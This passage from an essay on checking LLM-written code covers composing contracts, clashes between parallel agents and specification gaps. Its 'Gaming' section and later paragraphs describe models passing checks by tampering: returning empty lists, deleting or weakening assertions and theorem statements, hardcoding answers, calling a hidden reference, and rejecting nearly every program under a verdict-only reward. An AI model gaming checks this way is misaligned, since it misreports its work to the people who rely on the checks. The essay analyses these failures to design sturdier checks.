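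The 95 percent figure depends on assumptions that often don't hold. One is that a second try is independent of the first. When Kodetzki and colleagues had models fill gaps in Java methods, a model usually succeeded in all ten runs or in none. Suppose half of the errors recur on every try, so that each module has a 5 percent chance of being one the model always gets wrong. Then even with a perfect check and three tries, all 50 modules are right only about 8 percent of the time. A perfect check would still identify the two or three modules that typically need a person or a different model. But if an imperfect check has a separate chance of missing the error in each new version, unlimited retries will eventually lead it to accept a wrong version of every such module.

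Errors in different modules may also be correlated, which would make the starting figure too pessimistic. If a model either understands a project and gets every module right, or misunderstands it and gets them all wrong, then a 90 percent success rate per module means a 90 percent success rate for the program even without checks, so local checks have much less to fix. The model's errors may also be correlated with the check's, as happens when the same model writes both the code and the check, and then the check misses more than its average error rate suggests.

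The calculation gives only the probability that every module meets its own specification. If those specifications together describe the intended program only four times in five, the probability of getting that program falls from 95 percent to 76 percent.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) comes closest to testing the calculation. It divides a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors at each one. Each step must be small enough that the model is likely to answer correctly and no wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. This condition fails if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a step, and few programming projects can be divided into steps that small.

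Proofs can give a language model local, checkable goals. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of a verified compiler in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. The agent wrote a lemma, ran the proof checker, read the error and tried again, sometimes for many hours without supervision. Nearly every step had a sound check, and an existing proof of a similar result showed how to divide up the work. Still, the agent got stuck a few times, and the author had to explain the reasoning in plain language.

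### Correct functions, wrong program

This program is meant to return the median of a list of grades:

```python
def distinct(xs):     # promises: each value in xs once, in ascending order
    return sorted(set(xs))

def middle(ys):       # needs: a non-empty list in ascending order
    return ys[len(ys) // 2]    # promises: the element in the middle

def median_grade(grades):
    return middle(distinct(grades))
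```

For the grades 2, 2, 2, 5 and 6, the median is 2, but the program returns 5. Both `distinct` and `middle` meet their specifications, and `distinct` returns the ascending list that `middle` requires. Their types, assertions and unit tests would all pass. The mistake is in `median_grade`, which calls `distinct`, a sort that removes duplicates, instead of an ordinary sort.

This is consistent with Hoare's rule for combining parts of a program. If the contract of `median_grade` required it to return the median of `grades`, a verifier would reject the function, because the contracts of the two smaller functions don't imply that result. Correct parts make a correct whole if somebody has specified the whole and checked that the parts' contracts imply that specification, so local goals can't replace it.

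Agents that work in parallel can make this kind of mistake even when none of them is careless. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a shop's price service. One agent adds a cache, which keeps copies of prices the program has already read, and changes the update function to delete the old copy. A second agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once directly in the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges the two without a conflict. But if the program has read a price of 100 and a bulk update then lowers it to 80, the program still returns 100. The cache works only if every update deletes the old copy, and the second agent couldn't have known that.

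Xia and colleagues produced such clashes on purpose by changing how 12 Django functions work while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old versions. The combined program failed tests in 105 of 108 runs, even though each half had passed them. A short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. But when models reimplemented 417 pairs of real Django changes, only one of 834 runs showed a clash. Human developers had already reviewed those changes and may have made them compatible, so the low figure doesn't show that clashes are rare in unreviewed work, and nobody seems to know how common they are.

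In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) split the methods of a single class between two agents running Claude Sonnet 4. To provoke disagreement, he told one agent to store data in lists and the other in dictionaries, and hid from both the code that sets up the shared data. With full descriptions and examples, the combined classes passed 58 percent of the tests, compared with 89 percent when one agent wrote the whole class. With only the methods' names and parameters, the pass rates were 25 percent for two agents and 56 percent for one.

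Another agent then tried to merge halves that two agents had written from names and parameters alone. With the full specification, it reached 89 percent, matching a single agent. An automatic report of the conflicts between the halves did not help, and it lowered the result by 6.6 points when the agent already had the full specification. This suggests a limit to the value of located errors, since the agent could see where the halves disagreed but needed the specification to decide which one was right.

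Repairing such conflicts afterwards generally works poorly. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), open models that worked in parallel and then had a model reconcile their changes solved at most 28 percent of the tasks the paper classes as contradictory. They solved 60 percent when one agent finished and handed its work to the next. To avoid such conflicts, *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a schedule in which agents running at the same time work on separate parts of the code, and changes to an interface are merged before the code that depends on them. Later edits can also break a correct module. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) counted 12 cases in which a main agent edited a subagent's module and at least five hidden tests that had been passing then failed.

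Formal contracts have the same weak point where functions meet, but a mismatch in Dafny makes the proof fail, while a mismatch between tested Python functions may produce a wrong median that nobody notices. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the contracts from Dafny programs of two to five functions and had models write new ones. Models had verified about 58 percent of programs on an earlier single-function benchmark. On chains of functions, the best model verified 2 percent, even with eight attempts per program. Often one function's postcondition was slightly too weak to imply the next function's precondition, which Xu and colleagues explain can break every later step of the proof. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and didn't get the verifier's messages, so the 2 percent is a poor guide to what agents can do now, given the proofs of zlib and the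 Signal library.

A function's callers can also be a good source for its specification. Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-Agent*, work out what a function should do from the code that calls it. One function in Claude's C compiler checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters, which wrongly excludes `nullptr`. When a model wrote a specification from the function's own code, it included the same mistake, but a specification based on the function's callers didn't.

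FM-Agent then has a model reason through each function separately. The model's reasoning can be wrong, so the system reports a bug only after it finds an input to the whole program that triggers it. It found 522 new bugs in systems that coding agents had written and that their developers had already checked with unit tests, integration tests and comparisons with other programs. This is strong evidence that checking functions one at a time finds faults that other methods miss, although confirming them required a test of the whole program.

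### Gaming a type, an assertion and a reference

An agent that only wants its sorter accepted has different options under different checks:

| Check | Easiest way to pass without sorting | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The result has type `list[int]` | Return an empty list | A more precise type |
| An assertion that the output is in order | Return an empty list | Another assertion about contents |
| Assertions about order and contents | Delete or weaken an assertion | Make the assertions read-only |
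| Reference outputs that the agent can read | Store the answers in a table | New inputs |
| A hidden reference program and new inputs | Find the reference program and call it | Run the sorter where it can't reach the reference |

The remedies either make the check stronger or keep it out of the agent's reach, but none makes it more local. If anything, local checks are easier for the agent to tamper with, because types and contracts usually sit in the same file as the code, which the agent must be able to edit. A hidden reference is a global check, and the agent can't edit it because it can't find it.

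People who build verification tools already guard against this problem. Liu, Peng and colleagues use a code-writing prompt that forbids the model from changing the specification, because models otherwise weaken postconditions until the proof is trivial. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) compares each submitted proof with the original program and blocks any change to the program's logic. The write-up of the 7,800-line compiler proof also warns that models can "silently weaken theorem statements". In a project with 50 contracts, a model could weaken any of them, and a person who reviews only the final result may miss every change.

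One advantage of local checks is that gaming them is easier to detect afterwards. A text search finds an `any` type, and a diff shows a deleted assertion. If a program has matched a reference by a trick, the only sign may be an unusually good score.

Checks that require evidence are also harder to game than checks that accept an answer alone. When Arbiter's training rewarded only correct verdicts, the model could do well by rejecting nearly every program, because 85 percent of those it judged were faulty. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent, and it almost stopped running tests. Deng and colleagues then made three quarters of the reward for a faulty program depend on finding an input that made it fail. The trained model found such inputs for 62.7 percent of faulty programs, up from 40.6 percent before training. A program's failure on a valid input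 is hard to fake, whether the input tests one function or the entire program.

### How much freedom the checks leave

In his March 2026 essay, Regehr argues that developers can't trust a language model to do something well when it has the option of doing it badly, so they should remove that option. He calls each aspect of a program that no check controls a degree of freedom, and he aims to leave none. On this view, the number of bad programs that can still pass matters much more than whether a check applies to a line, a function or a whole compiler.

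For a small example, one can count what is left. Take the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]` and consider all outputs that are lists of at most four numbers from 0 to 3:

| Condition on the output | Outputs that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| None | 341 |
| In ascending order | 70 |
| In ascending order and four numbers long | 35 |
| Same contents as the input | 12 |
| In ascending order, with the same contents | 1 |
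| Equal to the reference output | 1 |

The full contract explains a failure better than the reference does, but a program that passes is equally good under either check.

Regehr's best evidence is the compiler functions that Codex wrote while one tool checked their soundness and another measured their precision. Programmers call them transfer functions because they carry facts about an operation's inputs over to its result. Suppose a compiler has determined that one number ends in the bits `??10` and another in `0?1?`, where `?` is an unknown bit. It has to work out the bitwise AND of the two, which has a 1 only where both numbers have one.

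| Claim about the result | True for all possible inputs? | Bits claimed |
|---|---|---|
| `????` | yes | 0 |
| `0?10` | yes | 3 |
| `0010` | no, the second bit can be 1 | 4 |

A function that must be sound and as precise as possible has to return `0?10`, though `????` would pass a soundness check and `0010` would get a higher precision score. Regehr reports that Codex was "not bad" at writing such functions even without the tools. Local feedback alone can't explain its improvement with them, because a precision score measures the whole function's behaviour and need not show which line to improve. But this is one kind of function, small and with an exact mathematical definition, and few programming tasks have two such good checks that penalize opposite errors.

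*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) shows what can happen when a specification leaves a choice open and nobody notices. Models wrote replacements for common Python libraries from specifications, and the researchers then ran tests that people had written for the originals. Every module met its specification, but for 33 of 40 modules the tests failed to import names that the specification had never fixed. Modules with tighter specifications passed more of the tests, as Regehr would predict.

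Tightness isn't sufficient either. A test of whether a compiled Linux kernel starts is very demanding, yet Carlini's agents made little progress with it until they could trace failures to particular files. A check can also be strict about the wrong thing, like the SWE-bench tests that reject correct patches for using a different function name. Regehr's own list of what makes a good check includes being local and easy to interpret, so he probably wouldn't see the two views as rivals. Tightness limits which faulty programs can pass, and useful feedback helps the agent find a program that passes. A developer who can have only one should probably choose tightness, because a stuck agent wastes time and money, while a loose check lets faults through unnoticed.

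Regehr also lists what he has no good check for, starting with architecture. In the JustHTML project, a person steered the agents to a workable design. He also lists duplicated and needlessly complicated code. A coding agent once gave him the LLVM tool he wanted along with an elaborate system for coordinating threads, though he notes that LLVM is single-threaded. Code like that doesn't make any test fail. Measuring test coverage can reveal code that never runs, but if a developer just tells the agent to raise the coverage, it can write tests that run the useless code and check nothing. Regehr also sees no way to automate judgements about the polish of a graphical interface.

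Security is also on his list, because fuzzers miss defects such as the misuse of a cryptographic library. He advised against using generated code wherever security matters, at least in the near future. That part of the list has shrunk since March, because agents have proved forward secrecy for the Signal library and the absence of crashes for 239 fuzz harnesses. But those proofs cover only the properties somebody stated, and an attacker can exploit any weakness that nobody thought to rule out.
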